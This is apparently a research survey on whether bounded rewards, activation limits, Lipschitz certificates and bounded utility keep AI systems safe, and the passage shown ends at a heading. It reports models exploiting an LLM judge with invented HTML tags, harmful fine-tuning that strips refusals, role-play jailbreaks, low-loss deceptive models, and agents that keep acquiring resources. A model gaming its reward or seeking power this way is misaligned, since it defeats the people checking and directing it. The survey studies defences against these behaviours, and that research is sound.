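The method approximates the penalty's effect by computing the gradient, moving the weights slightly along it and computing the gradient again. This raised the time for one update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in runs where generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

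One of their experiments is also a direct test of a bounded reward. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K school mathematics problems, with a small language model as the judge. The judge saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of test problems that the models really solved:

| Training | 0.5 billion weights | 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
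| No regularisation | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularisation, the larger model lost almost all its ability to solve the problems, although its reward could never exceed 5. The smaller model learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient norm rose as the exploitation began, which could serve as a warning. These runs had no KL penalty, so the limit of exp(1/β) did not apply, and bounding the reward alone gave no protection.

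The gradient penalty also did better than the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF. On a set of general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the gradient penalty won 59.2% of comparisons with reference answers, versus 52.8% with the KL penalty and 44.2% with neither.

A related experiment shows that a policy can move further from its starting point and still exploit the reward model less. Ackermann and colleagues periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy. In theory, i rounds of training with these resets have the same optimum as one round with β/i, so for rewards between 0 and 1 the limit loosens from exp(1/β) to exp(i/β). Yet in a summarisation task judged by a gold reward model, the resets raised a billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. Lowering β without resets did not match this. The researchers attribute the gain to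 long training between resets, which let the policy settle in flatter regions, where the reward model was more accurate. A larger Qwen model did not benefit (82.0% against 82.5%).

The theory behind the gradient penalty assumes that responses vary continuously, but text is discrete. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the penalty could favour a broad plateau where the proxy is wrong, though they did not see this happen. A judge that gives full marks to every confident answer would create such a plateau, and a bounded reward might too. Under Preference as Reward, the slope of the sigmoid is only about 0.00005 for an exploit that scores 10 points above the reference response. Combining Preference as Reward with the gradient penalty could therefore hide the steep gradient that would otherwise have revealed the exploit.

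## Does limiting a model's internal activations keep its behaviour safe?

Some limits on hidden states make language models safer, but not because they keep activations small. In one experiment, harmful training made a model unsafe even though a limit kept its hidden states close to the original model's. Limits on one meaningful direction, or on the final hidden states for a few risky prompts, worked much better. They seem to work by holding the model near its own earlier, safer behaviour, so they can only preserve safety it already had.

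### Small drift, large harm

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests. Companies that host models often let customers fine-tune them (train them further on the customers' own examples), and a few harmful examples can be enough to remove the refusals. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) studied defences against this harmful fine-tuning.

One family of defences limits drift, the distance between the hidden states of the model being trained and those of the original model. The idea is that a model whose hidden states have barely moved should behave much as it did before. Lu, Sha and colleagues tested this by training a model on harmful examples while tightly restricting its drift. They measured safety by the harmful score, the percentage of responses that a separate moderation model classified as harmful.

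Between steps 120 and 480 of this training, the drift in hidden states stayed near 35 while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. Ordinary training on harmless tasks caused more drift than that. Limiting the distance between the new and original weights did no better. That distance was 0.90 at step 60 and 0.88 at step 600, but the harmful score rose from 8 to 73 over the same period. Harmless training moved the weights by more than 2.

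The distance a hidden state moves is a poor measure of safety because it ignores direction. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever the first entry of its hidden state is positive, and the hidden state for some harmful request is (3, 4). Moves to (3, 9) and (−2, 4) both have length 5, but only the second ends the refusal. To rule out every move that ends the refusal, a limit on distance would have to keep all moves shorter than 3, which would also block most of the harmless changes that a customer wants from fine-tuning.

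### Anchoring the response to risky prompts

The defence that Lu, Sha and colleagues propose also limits drift, but only at the last layer and for a few prompts. Before fine-tuning, the company records the original model's final hidden states for some risky requests. During fine-tuning, a penalty on the squared distance keeps the new model's final hidden states for those requests close to the recorded ones. The penalty affects hidden states for other prompts only through the weights they share.

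They compared this with other defences on Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The training sets mixed harmful examples with one of four ordinary tasks, and the table gives averages over the four:

| Defence | What it restricts | Harmful score | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| Vaccine | drift of hidden states | 62.5 | 73.3 |
| Lisa | distance of weights from the original | 52.5 | 73.5 |
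| DeepAlign | changes to the output | 25.1 | 76.0 |
| Anchoring | final hidden states for eight risky prompts | 5.7 | 78.2 |

Anchoring did not reduce task performance, and it kept the average harmful score below 10 in two other models of similar size. A single anchor worked almost as well as eight, reducing the harmful score on one task from 67.8 to about 6.

Lu, Sha and colleagues attribute this to the layout of the final hidden states. Harmful requests not used as anchors were at an average squared distance of about 2.5 from the anchor, compared with 6.8 for harmless requests. Holding one point in place therefore tends to hold nearby points in place too.

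The position of the limit mattered as much as the choice of prompts. The same penalty gave a harmful score of 76.8 at layer 2 and 55.9 at layer 30, but only 5.8 at layer 32, the last layer. When the penalty was applied at an earlier layer, training could still change the layers after it, much as the output weights grew in earlier experiments when a normalisation layer limited only the hidden state.

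Anchoring does not address jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safety training. It limits how fine-tuning can change a model, and jailbreaks work without changing the weights.

### Holding one direction steady

A limit can also apply to a single component of the hidden state. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses the refusal direction. Researchers find this direction by subtracting a model's average hidden state on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Earlier work had found that the component along this direction strongly influences whether a model refuses.

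Du and colleagues observed that the refusal direction itself turned during fine-tuning in all three models they examined, most sharply in the first pass through the data. They added a penalty to the training loss:

α · |r·h − r·h₀|

Here r is the original refusal direction, scaled to length 1, h is the current hidden state for a token of the training text, and h₀ is the original model's hidden state for the same token. The full penalty sums this term over layers and tokens. In the example above, with r = (1, 0), moving from (3, 4) to (3, 9) adds no penalty, while moving to (−2, 4) adds a penalty of 5α.

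With α at 0.1 or 0.2, the penalty made the models safer without hurting their performance on the new task. Raising α to 1 or 2 made them safer still, but they gained less from fine-tuning, probably because the penalty limits a direction that the layers also use for other purposes. Du and colleagues balanced safety and performance better by applying the strong penalty only early in training and adding about 1,000 safety examples to the data.

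Both kinds of penalty require the company hosting the model to run the training, so they offer no protection once a developer publishes the weights. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied changes to the weights before release that slow later training. They conclude that such changes can help prevent accidental misuse, but prove that a broad class of them, including their own method, cannot stop an attacker with enough knowledge. Their method makes parts of some weight matrices larger, so smaller internal numbers are not always safer.

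### Finding the Assistant Axis

Unlike the limits discussed so far, which act during training, activation capping acts while a model is in use. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested its effect on harmful answers directly. They started from the view that a language model can play many characters and that chatbot training makes a helpful assistant the default. They suspected that some harmful behaviour occurs when the model slips into another character.

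To find a direction for this, they listed 275 roles, such as reviewer, bard and ghost. For each role they combined five instructions with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. A second language model judged whether each response really played the part, and the researchers discarded those that didn't. They then averaged the hidden states over the remaining responses to get one vector per role. The same questions, with no role to play, gave a vector for the default assistant. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

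axis = average default hidden state − average of the role vectors

The axis was computed separately at every layer of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For example, if the default state averages (4, 1) and the roles average (1, 1), subtracting the roles' average from the default state's gives an axis of (3, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling to length 1.

The role vectors varied most along a line whose cosine similarity to this direction was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, so the direction was not an arbitrary product of the subtraction. The consultant and reviewer roles lay near the same end of the line as the default assistant, and the bard and ghost roles lay near the other end.

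Models also moved along the axis in ordinary conversation. When another language model played the user, the models mostly stayed near the assistant end while discussing coding and writing. All three moved away from that end in conversations that resembled therapy or pressed them about their own nature.

Distance from the assistant end predicted harm only moderately. After a first exchange in character, a model's position correlated with its rate of harmful answers in the next exchange, with a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Responses near the assistant end very rarely led to harm, though.

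### Activation capping

Activation capping sets a minimum for the component of the hidden state along the axis:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the threshold. If the component h·v is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the formula raises it to τ and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. Although it is called a cap, it sets a lower limit on the component in the assistant direction, which limits movement towards other characters.

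Take v = (1, 0), τ = 2 and a hidden state of (−1, 3). The component along the axis is −1, so the minimum is −3 and the new hidden state is

(−1, 3) + 3 · (1, 0) = (2, 3)

Activation capping leaves a hidden state of (5, 3) unchanged. It lengthened the first vector, (−1, 3), from 3.16 to 3.61, so it does not keep hidden states small. Capping the length at 2 instead would shrink (−1, 3) to about (−0.63, 1.90), which still points away from the assistant.

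Lu, Gallagher and colleagues set τ so that a quarter of the responses they had collected while looking for the axis fell below it. This value was close to the default assistant's average. Capping one layer was not enough, and the best results came from capping layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

Capping activations reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that told the model to play a harmful character. It did not reduce overall performance on four other tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved it.

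A 60% reduction still leaves many harmful answers. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would leave a success rate of roughly 26% to 35%. The same models gave harmful answers to the harmful questions only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time without a jailbreak. The 60% figure may also slightly overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the best of many settings using these same prompts.

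Individual conversations suggest that capping can help even when no one is attacking the model. In one, a simulated user became more isolated and hinted at suicide, and Llama's replies endorsed the wish to leave the world behind. When Lu, Gallagher and colleagues replayed the user's messages with capping, the replies recognised the signs of distress and encouraged contact with other people. These are a few chosen examples, and they did not test reasoning models or frontier models.

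*Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2024) had already used a penalty function to confine activations to a safe region as a defence against jailbreaks. It found the largest activation shifts in the lower and middle layers, whereas capping worked best in the middle to late layers.

### The same axis in other languages

A separate group has confirmed part of this result. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the search for the axis in 31 languages, using Qwen3-32B and a smaller set of roles and questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as between two runs of their own procedure.

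They tested steering, which adds a fixed amount of the axis to every hidden state, and did not rerun capping, which corrects only the states below a threshold. Across nine languages, strong steering towards the assistant reduced the rate of clear, useful help with harmful requests under a role-playing jailbreak from 51.1% to 22.9%. This supports the claim that the direction affects harmful behaviour, although the evidence comes from one of the models in which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had found the effect.

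The threshold did not carry over to other languages. In English, the model's average default state lay above the published threshold, so capping would not change it. It lay below the threshold in all 30 other languages, and generally further below in languages with less text on the web. A threshold set in English would therefore alter even the model's ordinary behaviour in Swahili or Bengali. Capping itself would have to be tested to find out whether this would make the answers safer, worse or both.

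The axis also pointed in a different direction in each language, with cosine similarity to the English axis ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. But strong steering along the English axis reduced harmful help about as much as steering along each language's own axis, so an approximate direction may be enough when the steering is strong.

### Giving a concept a known place

The methods above search for a useful direction after a model has learned its own internal layout. An alternative is to choose where a concept will go before training. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* describes early experiments in which a tiny network compressed each colour into four numbers and then reconstructed it. Extra training penalties drew red towards a fixed point, and the other colours formed a wheel around it.

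Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, used such a layout to remove red. Their network rescaled every hidden state to length 1, and a penalty pulled labelled examples of red towards the first dimension:

1 − h·v, where v = (1, 0, 0, 0)

The penalty is zero when h points exactly along v. Only about 83 in 96,000 training examples had a label for red, and some of those labels were wrong, but all 60 training runs produced the intended layout.

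Removing the part of the hidden state that pointed towards red then affected red and little else. If the network had nothing left to go on and produced mid-grey, the average squared error for pure red would be

((1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²) / 3 = 0.25

In the model that Fraser and Wielopolski selected for its precision, the error rose from 0 to 0.28 for red and stayed at 0 for lime, cyan, purple and the greys.

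Removing red permanently was harder. Setting the weights for the first dimension to zero destroyed red but also cyan, its opposite on the colour wheel, because cyan used that dimension too. The researchers fixed this by adding a fifth dimension and further penalties that kept other colours out of the dimension reserved for red. Zeroing the weights then raised the error for red by 0.34 and did not change it for cyan.

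These experiments show that a few imperfect labels can determine where a network stores a simple concept, and that the concept can be removed cleanly only if nothing else shares that space. They don't show that this would work for deception in a language model. Colours have three dimensions and a natural geometry, and anyone can check whether a colour is red. *Selective regularization* acknowledges that its networks had only a few hundred weights, that labelling deception is far more subjective, and that imposing structure on a larger model might reduce its abilities. A large model would also have many more places to represent the concept outside the reserved one.

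### Is it the bound or what the bound knows?

When limits on activations keep a model safe, the restriction alone is probably not the reason. The drift experiment is strong evidence for this, since a tight limit on the overall movement of hidden states did not preserve safety. Steering also reduced harmful answers without limiting anything. In the colour network, every hidden state had the same length and only its direction marked it as red, so length mattered less than direction, as with reward models.

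The effect of a cap also depends on its direction. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues capped activations along the direction in which the role vectors varied most. This direction was similar to the Assistant Axis, but capping along it prevented fewer harmful answers than capping along the axis itself. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses a comparable cap to keep hidden states near a direction associated with coherent English. A stricter test would cap the same model along random directions, with thresholds that changed the hidden states by the same amount.

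The bound is still useful because it limits side effects. Steering shifts every hidden state, even when the model is already behaving well, while a cap acts only below its threshold. This may be why capping reduced capability so little.

Targeted limits may instead work because they contain knowledge of what is harmful, but the evidence is mixed. The refusal direction fits this explanation because it comes from comparing harmful and harmless requests, and adding safety examples made the limit on it more effective. The Assistant Axis fits less well. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues found it by comparing the default assistant with other characters, including harmless ones, and it hardly separates an angel from a demon. A single risky prompt was also enough as an anchor, though it contains very little information about harm in general. The same prompts failed as anchors at earlier layers, so knowing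 which requests are risky does not help if the limit is at the wrong layer.

A better explanation is that these limits are based on how one particular model acts when it is behaving well. The anchors are hidden states from the original model's own responses to risky requests, the refusal direction comes from differences in how that model represents harmful and harmless requests, and the Assistant Axis points towards its default character. Earlier training had already produced most of the safe behaviour, and the limit keeps the model close to it.

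The limits therefore also inherit the original model's faults. Lu, Sha and colleagues acknowledge that their anchors cannot make an unsafe model safe. The same should be true of capping. If a model's default character flattered its users or misled them, a floor at its usual position on the axis would help keep it doing so.

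## What does a mathematical bound guarantee about behaviour?

A bound on a network's sensitivity can guarantee that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer, but not that the answer is right. For capable language models, the bounds researchers have proved are too loose to be useful. Another kind of proof limits the chance that training leaves the weights in an unsafe region, but it works only if someone defines the region in advance and every model in it has a measurably higher training loss.

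### From a logit gap to a certificate

Earlier sections showed that limits on size put a ceiling on confidence and prevent training from making a response more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was before. A limit on sensitivity gives a guarantee about the answer itself. Researchers want this guarantee because of adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network give a different answer. Testing can find such changes but can't rule them out. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern in which defences work against known attacks and then fail against stronger or better-tuned ones.

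Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, calculated a guaranteed safe distance from two quantities, the Lipschitz constant L and the gap m between the top two logits. If the input changes by a distance s, the vector of logits moves by at most L · s. To change the answer, the top logit and the runner-up have to meet. The shortest move that achieves this lowers one by m/2 and raises the other by m/2, which has length

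√((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2

The answer therefore cannot change as long as

s < m / (√2 · L)

If the top class leads the runner-up by m = 2 and the network's Lipschitz constant is L = 10, no input change shorter than 0.14 alters the answer. Other classes are further behind, so they need a larger change to overtake the top class. Researchers call this radius a certificate. Once they know L, they can compute it from a single run of the network, because each prediction includes the scores that determine m. Determining exactly whether any small change alters the answer is much harder. For common ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in all cases.

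A large gap gives no protection without a small Lipschitz constant L. Brau and colleagues plotted the gap around one CIFAR-10 image. In an ordinary 56-layer ResNet, it fell from 10.2 to 0 within a distance of about 0.07, which implies that L was at least about 100. A network built to have L = 1 had a gap of only about 0.34, but its certificate was about 0.24.

A small L gives no protection by itself. Dividing every logit by 10 turns m = 2 and L = 10 into m = 0.2 and L = 1, but the radius is still 0.14 because it depends on the ratio of m to L. Ordinary training can widen the gap m by scaling up the logits, but this raises L by the same factor. If the design fixes L, training can widen the gap only by moving the decision boundary further from the examples.

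### Sensitivity multiplies through depth

The simplest way to bound L is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers. If two successive layers can each double the distance between two inputs, together they can quadruple it. Fifty such layers allow a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, so a logit gap of 2 gives a certificate of about 10⁻¹⁵.

A transformer easily reaches a factor of 2 per layer. A layer that returns its input has a constant of 1, but adding its output to the residual stream doubles the stream.

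Keeping every hidden state the same length does not prevent this growth. Suppose normalisation puts every hidden state on a circle of radius 1, and each layer doubles the state's angle. Two inputs that start 10⁻¹⁵ radians apart will be about 1.1 radians (65 degrees) apart after fifty layers.

Multiplying the constants can also greatly overstate a network's sensitivity. If one layer doubles the first entry of a vector and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, the product of their constants is 4, but the two layers together leave the vector unchanged. Brau and colleagues say such estimates are typically far too pessimistic.

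Muon with weight decay limits each layer's factor, but not tightly enough. A Muon update can raise the largest factor by which a weight matrix stretches a vector, w, by at most the learning rate η. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks it at the same time, and the two balance when

w = w · (1 − ηλ) + η, which gives w = 1/λ

*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) multiplies limits of this kind across the layers to bound how fast the logit gap can change. With λ = 0.1, the limit is 10 per layer, so ten layers together still allow a factor of 10 billion.

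### Image classifiers with L = 1

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the product of these constants is also at most 1, however deep the network is. Orthogonal weight matrices meet this condition because they only rotate or reflect vectors. A penalty during training can bring matrices close to orthogonal, but it doesn't guarantee the limit. Some designs instead compute each matrix from unrestricted numbers with a formula whose result always meets the condition, which requires extra computation during training.

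The main advance in 2026 was in image classifiers. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with L = 1 and up to 2 billion weights, while most earlier systems of this type had at most 32 million. Their optimiser keeps each matrix orthogonal as it updates it, with only occasional correction for rounding. The network combines information from neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some values one position, which reorders numbers without magnifying differences.

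The table gives results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. An image counts as certified only if the network classifies it correctly and the certificate reaches the stated radius. The earlier models are BRONet at the smaller radius and LiResNet at the larger one, both trained without generated images.

| Radius | Model | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | Earlier model | 49.3% | 37.6% |
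| 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 | Earlier model | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

BRONet had already reached 40.7% at the smaller radius with extra generated images, so part of that gain did not require LipNeXt. The improvement at radius 1 is larger, but training for the wider guarantee reduced LipNeXt's ordinary accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0%.

These radii are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 36/255 is about 0.14, the same as in the worked example. Within that radius, an attacker could change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 brightness steps, or every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by about a tenth of a step.

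### Transformers with an enforced bound

Hu and colleagues avoided attention because its sensitivity is hard to control. Suppose three tokens have hidden states 0, R and −R, each a single number, and an attention head uses these directly as queries, keys and values. The first token's attention logits are all 0, so it attends equally to all three and the output is 0. Moving its hidden state from 0 to a small value s changes the output by about

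s · (2R² + 1) / 3

The head magnifies the change about 67 times when R = 10 and 6,667 times when R = 100. No single L holds for every R, but one does if the hidden states are bounded, so here a bound on size helps to bound sensitivity. LayerNorm could bound the hidden states, but its own Lipschitz constant is unbounded.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, removed the normalisation layers and limited the hidden states through the weights. They also replaced the residual sum with a weighted average. With N layers, each step computes

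(N − 1)/N · x + 1/N · layer(x)

This cannot magnify a difference if the layer itself cannot. Attention scores were divided by d, the number of entries in each query, instead of √d, because long queries and keys that line up can produce much larger scores than random ones.

Three methods are meant to limit the singular values of every weight matrix after each training step. These values are the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Suppose they are 4, 1.5 and 0.5, and the limit is 2. Spectral normalisation shrinks the whole matrix, giving 2, 0.75 and 0.25. Spectral capping aims to lower only the excess, giving 2, 1.5 and 0.5. The spectral hammer resets only the largest value at each step, so it can fail when several grow at once. In 2,400 small training runs, the Muon optimiser gave a lower loss than AdamW for the same Lipschitz bound.

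Newhouse and colleagues then trained transformers with 145 million weights on web text. Accuracy is the share of tokens predicted correctly in text kept out of training:

| Model | Limit on singular values | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
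| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

(They measured the limit on singular values in units that adjust for the shape of each matrix.)

The tight bound reduced accuracy by almost half. A bounded model matched the ordinary one only with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. At that bound, the certificate is still true but covers no change that anyone could make, because the certified radius for any realistic logit gap is far below 10⁻⁴⁵, roughly the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

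The constraints did help training. The constrained models trained stably without normalisation layers, QK-norm or soft-capping, whereas the same architecture diverged when the constraints were removed. Newhouse and colleagues take the small activations as a sign that the real sensitivity is far below the bound of 10²⁶⁴. That is plausible, but a function can have small outputs and still be highly sensitive, as the sin(1000x) example in the first section shows.

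In a simple case, a tighter bound came with better resistance to attack. Newhouse and colleagues compared two small image classifiers that both scored about 45% on CIFAR-10, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. An attacker had to change images more to fool the classifier with the smaller bound. On unaltered images, that classifier gave the correct class a lower average probability, but the probability fell more slowly under attack.

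Progress on transformers since then has been mostly theoretical or limited to images. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes substantial work on certified transformers, especially for vision. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional image models. They consider Lipschitz limits in transformers more useful for stable training than for certification.

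### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate shows that small changes to an input won't change the model's answer, but not that the answer is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong on nearby inputs. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same answer has a Lipschitz constant of 0, so it is completely stable but useless. Researchers can count the answers that are both correct and certified on a labelled test set, but a deployed system has no labels to check against.

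The usual distances don't match differences in meaning between texts. Swapping one word for another replaces a whole vector, so there is no small continuous change to certify. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes using Levenshtein distance instead, which is the minimum number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. The LipsLev method trains convolutional text classifiers with L = 1 under this distance, so a certificate covers a number of character edits.

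Even this distance can group the wrong texts together. "The drug is now safe" and "The drug is not safe" differ by one character. A classifier that judges whether a text calls a drug safe should label them differently, so a certificate that covers one edit would guarantee a mistake on one of them. "This medicine no longer poses any danger" means much the same as the first sentence but is dozens of edits away, so a certificate that covers only a few edits would not include it.

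A certificate gives no information about inputs outside its radius. Many jailbreaks add whole paragraphs to a request, which is far more than a few edits. A certificate for one prediction also leaves much of a language model's behaviour unconstrained. Models often sample the next token instead of always choosing the most likely one, so the output can change even when the top token stays the same.

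The guarantee also depends on the software that computes it. A common method for estimating a matrix's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. If the true L is 10 and the program uses 8, it reports a radius of 0.18 instead of 0.14. Tobler and colleagues, cited by Brau and colleagues, found exploitable flaws in a widely used certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42% of test images of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

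### Bounding where training goes

A Lipschitz certificate concerns inputs to a trained network. *Avoiding unsafe sets when training with Langevin Dynamics* (Oberman, 2026) instead bounds the probability that training puts the weights in an unsafe region, such as the set of weights that make a model write code with a hidden backdoor. Langevin dynamics is an idealised form of noisy training in which the weights move down the gradient of the loss while noise of strength σ pushes them in random directions.

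After a long time, the probability of finding the weights near a given point is proportional to

exp(−2 · loss / σ²)

With σ² = 0.1, a point whose loss is 0.5 above the minimum is about 0.00005 times as likely as the minimum. The probability of a region also depends on its volume. Oberman proves that when the noise is strong enough, this probability shrinks exponentially as the number of weights grows, unless the region's volume grows fast enough to cancel the effect.

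Training stops after a finite time, so Oberman also bounds the probability of being in the region at time t:

probability at time t ≤ p + √(χ² · p) · exp(−ct)

Here p is the region's long-run probability, c is the smallest curvature of the loss, and χ² is the χ² divergence of the starting weight distribution from the long-run one. If p is one in a million and χ² is 10,000, the limit starts at about 10% and falls to two in a million once ct reaches 11.5.

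The early period matters because training can pass through an unsafe region on its way to a safe one. In Oberman's example, a single weight starts at 10, the loss is lowest at 0, and the unsafe region runs from 4 to 6. The long-run probability that the weight is in the unsafe region is about 0.003%, but at time 0.69 it is about 75%. This is harmless if developers only use the finished model, but not if they stop training early or let the model act during training.

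Oberman gives a bound under which the probability of being in the region never exceeds M · p, provided the starting distribution is nowhere more than M times as dense as the long-run one. In the example, M is infinite because all the starting probability sits on one point. M is also infinite in ordinary fine-tuning, which starts from one fixed set of weights. The other bound can be used once noise has spread the weights a little, but χ² may then be enormous, and the time before the bound becomes useful can grow in proportion to the number of weights.

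The proofs also treat training as continuous, with equally strong noise in every direction, whereas real training takes separate steps with uneven noise. Oberman extends part of the result to separate steps but not to uneven noise. The main results also assume a loss with a single basin, which Oberman suggests reading as a model of fine-tuning or late training. The bounds over time extend to some losses with more complicated shapes.

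The most demanding assumption is that someone specifies the unsafe region in advance. In the proof, an alarm function assigns a number to every setting of the weights, and the unsafe region contains all settings whose number is above a threshold. For a known insecure coding pattern, the function could measure how often a model produces the pattern on a fixed set of prompts. Nobody can write such a function for a failure they haven't thought of, or for deception that appears only in situations they haven't tested.

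Every setting in the region must also have a loss clearly above the minimum. Oberman acknowledges that a deceptive model with a low loss violates this assumption. A policy that exploits its reward model also violates it if the training loss is the negative of the proxy reward, because the exploit then lowers the loss. Oberman argues that the idealised process rules out reward hacking because it follows only the stated loss and no hidden objective. This does not help when the stated loss favours the exploit. The safety plan that motivated the work relies on a separate guardrail, which screens the model's outputs, to catch unsafe models that the loss cannot distinguish from safe ones.

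## Can a system with bounded internals still optimise without limit?

A system whose internal numbers stay small can still search as hard as its computing time allows. Picking the best of several options only requires comparing their scores, and small scores are as easy to compare as large ones. Keeping activations small neither bounds an agent's utility, which would change the risks it takes, nor limits how selectively it chooses, which could limit the expected harm.

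### Squashing keeps the order

Suppose a system scores three plans at 1, 2 and 10, then applies tanh so that no score exceeds 1. The results are 0.762, 0.964 and 0.999999996, so the third plan still wins. Any strictly increasing function leaves the ranking unchanged.

Maier and colleagues point out that training can maximise exp(−loss) instead of minimising the loss. If the loss is never negative, exp(−loss) lies between 0 and 1. Ordinary training with cross-entropy is therefore equivalent to maximising a bounded score, and whether an objective counts as bounded may depend only on the chosen scale.

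Rounding makes saturation matter a little more. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh of anything above about 9 rounds to exactly 1, so plans with scores of 10 and 1,000 tie. In bfloat16, ties begin at about 3.5. A search that keeps the first of several tied plans may select a less extreme one, but a good plan can also tie with a terrible one. Dividing the scores by 100 before applying tanh separates 10 from 1,000 again, and training can produce that rescaling if it improves the objective.

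Squashing can still change training by weakening the incentive to push high scores higher, as the sigmoid rewards did in earlier experiments.

### What fits in a vector of fixed length

A hidden state with 768 entries, each either 1 or −1, always has length 27.7. There are about 10²³¹ such vectors. One could represent finishing a customer's task and another acquiring as much money as possible, and both would have the same length.

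A vector of bounded length can also represent large quantities. Forty entries, each 1 or −1, can encode any whole number up to about a trillion in binary, and the vector they form has length 6.3. The number of entries and the precision of the arithmetic do limit how much a hidden state can hold, but in a modern network that limit is far too high to rule out any particular goal.

### Bounded utility and risk

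The argument about order applies to outcomes that are certain. When outcomes are uncertain, an agent that maximises expected utility averages their utilities, and squashing each one first can reverse the agent's choice.

Suppose an agent can choose between a 1% chance of 10,000 units and a certain 50 units. The gamble is worth 100 units on average, so an agent that values every unit equally takes it. If the agent's utility for u units is instead u/(u + 100), the gamble is worth 0.01 × 0.990 = 0.0099 and the certain 50 is worth 0.333, so the agent takes the 50. No prize can make the gamble worth more than 0.01. Bounded utility therefore protects against bets on tiny chances of enormous gains, much as a bounded reward prevents a policy from profiting from very rare exploits with enormous scores.

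A bound on utility doesn't give the agent a reason to stop. For example, an agent whose utility is 0.99 with 9,900 units can raise it to 0.999 by acquiring another 90,000, and should do that if acting has no downside.

An agent can reach a stopping point if obtaining each unit also reduces its utility. One more unit adds about 100/(u + 100)² in utility, so if obtaining it subtracts 0.0001, the agent stops at 900. If the agent finds a way to cut that loss to a ten-thousandth of its size, it continues to 99,900. The stopping point depends on both the bound and the loss per unit, and a capable agent may be able to reduce the loss.

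### Agents that settle for enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI might put unlimited effort into a goal even if its utility reaches its maximum at a finite amount. An AI with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them. Counting them again slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded, and so does building better equipment to count with, so the AI can always have a reason to do more.

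Another proposal is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility passes a threshold. Bostrom objects that a sweeping plan can pass the threshold as easily as a modest one. In a 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong added that a satisficer can also pass the threshold by turning itself into a maximiser.

A plan can pass the threshold without being the one the agent picks. A satisficer that tries simple plans first would usually find an ordinary one and stop. Armstrong later moved towards this view, arguing that the real problem is that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. The threshold alone guarantees nothing, because the agent's choice depends mostly on the order in which it searches.

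A related idea comes from biology, where too much food or heat is as harmful as too little. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, cite the argument that goals with a target range lower the stakes of each objective and weaken the incentive for extreme behaviour. Such goals improve on a goal of "more" because they remove the benefit of overshooting. But Bostrom's objection still applies in a weaker form, because an agent that must keep a room at 20 degrees gains nothing from extra heat but may still gain from stopping anyone who might open a window.

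### Limiting selection with a quantiliser

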